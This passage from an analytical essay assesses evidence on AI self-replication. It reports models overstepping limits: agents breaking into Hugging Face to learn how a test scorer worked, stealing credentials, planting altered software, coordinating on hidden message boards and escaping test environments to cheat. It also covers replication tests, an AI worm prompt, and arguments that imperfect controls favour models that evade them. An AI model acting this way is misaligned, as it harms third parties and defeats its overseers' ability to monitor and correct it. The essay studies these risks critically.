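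That conclusion is stronger than the load-balancing results support. The paper defines self-replication as copying weights, code and supporting software to other machines without supervision, but in the load-balancing task the agent issued an ordinary command and Kubernetes created the replicas. The task also required more replicas. An agent that starts six when two would be enough wastes resources, but an engineer worried about slow responses might make the same mistake.

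In a more informative variation of the test, Zhang and colleagues forbade four of the models to use the cluster's resources while still requiring fast responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making replicas, and o4-mini made them in 20% of trials instead of 90%. Qwen3-32B still made them in 90%. Claude Sonnet 4, which never made more replicas than the task needed, still made two in every trial, breaking the ban each time. Its copying was a means to the assigned goal, as the argument predicts, but the two instructions conflicted, so any choice would have broken one of them.

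When the same task included a threat of shutdown, all four models made fewer replicas than under the standard instructions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet again made none. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate scenario in which the agent had to keep a service going under threat of termination. Their measure of risk combines how often a model made replicas with how far it exceeded the number required. Qwen3-32B scored above 0.70 out of 1 in both scenarios.

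*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the same kind of test and identifies the danger as "autonomous intent", an internal decision to replicate in response to conditions such as heavy load. The load-balancing task can't isolate such a decision very well, because an agent that has to relieve an overloaded service, and has a command for enlarging it, has received something close to an instruction to replicate.

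### What the agents copied in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without being told to. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to turn a known software weakness into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string as proof. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's runs started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

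The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

The agents in OpenAI's account copied login credentials, four private code repositories and private test data, but the account describes no agent copying a model's weights. The agents also installed a small program on Hugging Face's machines that collected commands from them and returned the results. This gave them control of more computers, but the program contained no model and could not plan anything itself.

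In a separate part of the incident, an agent planted altered software under a trusted name in a store that OpenAI's own test machines used. If one of those machines had loaded the software, the agent could have run commands on it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did load it. Even if one had, this would have spread the altered software without copying the agent itself.

The account doesn't describe the agents starting further agents either. OpenAI trains its models to launch a few subagents through a tool it provides, but says that in this case agents working on independent tasks communicated by improvised means. The number of agents exchanging messages grew partly because OpenAI launched more batches on 10 and 11 July. METR mentions that other agents designated one agent the "successor" of the agent that had set up the main message board, but OpenAI had started both. The successor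 was a later agent with the same task, and it found the board about ten hours after the board was created. It went on to send roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods.

METR warns that its data missed a small fraction of the messages and other activity, so it cannot completely rule out an attempt to copy weights. OpenAI's description of the response does not mention one. OpenAI reported that it shut down all workloads using that family of models by 23 July, found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July, and moved the weights to restricted storage.

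The evidence partly supports the instrumental argument and partly counts against it. The agents took drastic, unrequested steps because these seemed useful for their task, as the fourth premise requires. But these steps were gaining access, gathering information and recruiting one another, rather than copying themselves. Another copy would have added little when hundreds of agents were already available. Some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own task to help the rest, which does not look like a drive for self-preservation.

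The result also depended heavily on the set-up. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and harness from its public products could reduce the tendency to break into systems during this test more than 100-fold. A similar change might affect copying as much, though OpenAI did not measure that.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that Anthropic has reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Futurism recounts Anthropic's claim that a preview version of its Mythos model escaped a test environment, reached the internet and sent a message to a researcher's phone. Such an escape gives an agent new access without copying its weights elsewhere.

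### Selection among AI systems

A model could become more common without copying itself or trying to. Suppose a company releases two versions of a model that are identical except that customers find one slightly more pleasant. If the more pleasant version's installations grow by 5% each month relative to the other's, it will have more than three times as many after two years.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armed forces would favour AI systems that are good at getting themselves kept and spread. He argued that these systems would tend to be selfish in the sense that biologists apply to genes. AI systems arguably already have the variation, heredity and differences in fitness that natural selection requires.

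| What spreads | How versions differ | What a new version inherits | Who copies it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | people retrain or round them | whatever the change left alone | people who download and host them |
| A company's hosted model | each training run differs | data, methods and sometimes weights | the company |
| Prompts and agent files | people or agents edit them | the unedited text | mostly users, sometimes agents |

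In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent planners direct it. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people choose which animals breed and can select for docility and obedience. They think even a ruthless market would not necessarily favour selfish AI under that kind of control. Only for superintelligent systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision do they accept Hendrycks' conclusion that selection favours selfishness.

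The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this point may come soon. In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Much current work is of the breeder kind. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that most of their examples from AI development use repeated variation and selection to improve prompts or whole models, with people defining the benchmarks throughout. These are evolutionary algorithms that reward something other than copying.

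When a language model scores well, people make more copies of it, so the reward puts no pressure on the model to become better at copying itself. In the Z80 soup, by contrast, programs rewarded for arithmetic also had to write their own copies.

Müller and colleagues reply that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of their paper, thousands of years of breeding have made animals easier to control, whereas selecting AI for intelligence makes it better at deceiving people and escaping. They also warn that if a control on reproduction is imperfect, selection will most strongly favour AI that can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

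An imperfect control can favour the models that are best at evading it. Suppose a control stops 99% of unauthorised copies of an ordinary model but only half the copies of a variant. If both make the same number of copies, 50 copies of the variant survive for every ordinary one. If the control stopped every copy of both, there would be no surviving copies to select among. But this selection happens only if unauthorised copying is already under way and the variant passes on whatever lets it evade the control. The warning therefore explains more about how an escape would get worse than about how the first one would happen.

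According to the HUN-REN summary, harm doesn't require high intelligence, since the rabies virus has none and still manipulates its hosts. The summary also says that AI could evolve faster than organisms because a system can inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design. Retraining and notes can supply the variation that exact copying of weights lacks, but people currently do the retraining and start the agents that read the notes.

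Boudry said that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they said that AI systems "have already achieved self-replication without explicit prompting". They cite the second Fudan University paper, which reports some cases of copying without explicit instructions, but its main result came from systems told to replicate. They also cite Palisade's tests, in which the researchers prompted both the break-in and the copying. Müller and colleagues concede that none of this is yet a consequence of evolution.

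Their better argument is that tests can miss rare failures. Breeders of AI judge a system by its behaviour, but a model that does something catastrophic once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests without doing it. Selecting systems by their test results would therefore do little to remove that failure, however carefully people controlled the breeding.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague to use in regulation. They propose assessing how evolvable a deployment is and applying controls when it reaches measurable thresholds. Such an assessment could start by counting how many copies were made by people and how many by agents, since the argument between Boudry and Müller's group depends on who makes the copies.

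### Prompts and personas that spread

Text can replicate through language models and their users even when the models don't copy themselves. A chain letter spreads because it persuades readers to send it on, and a prompt could spread by causing a model to reproduce it where another model will read it.

In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi wrote a prompt that caused an AI email assistant to include the same prompt in its replies, where other assistants could pick it up. Their experiment, run on their own test system, shows that such copying is possible, but people wrote the copying instruction, as they did for Langton's loop.

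The more puzzling cases involve personas, the characters that a chatbot adopts in long conversations. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) collects examples from social media in which some users posted texts, often written with the chatbot and called "seeds", that were meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chats. The posts document this sharing, but Lopez's idea that the personas behave like parasites, with those that encourage posting becoming more common, is a hypothesis about selection.

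A test would have to rule out the equivalent of the contamination that Sumper and Luce worried about with RNA. Similar personas in separate chats could descend from a shared seed, or the same model might produce them repeatedly when people talk to it in similar ways. Researchers would need to compare chats that began with a seed to similar chats that didn't, then track whether the resulting personas led to more seeds. Seeds posted online might also enter the training data of later models and so outlast the model that helped to write them, but this too is conjecture.

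The message boards in the OpenAI incident are a better record of text spreading between agents without a user passing it on. In May 2026, during a training run, an agent left a note in a shared software store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. In July, after OpenAI rebuilt the store, agents devised a new way to post messages there. More than 50 joined the main board within a few hours of its first message, and they eventually sent over 70,000 messages and files.

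Some of what they passed on was reusable. Agents in separate runs reproduced a data-extraction technique that another agent had discovered. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found key material and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. The later agents inherited a capability from files in their surroundings, much as Anthropic's agents had inherited set-up notes, so nothing had to survive inside an agent.

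OpenAI's explanation for the boards also describes the part of the incident closest to by-product emergence. The company had trained models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes they generalised this to improvised channels. Training then reinforced the behaviour, and unauthorised data sharing between agents rose sharply during one run. The agents developed a habit of leaving and reading messages, but the messages were mostly requests, ideas and results rather than copies of earlier ones. The boards gained new readers because OpenAI kept starting agents.
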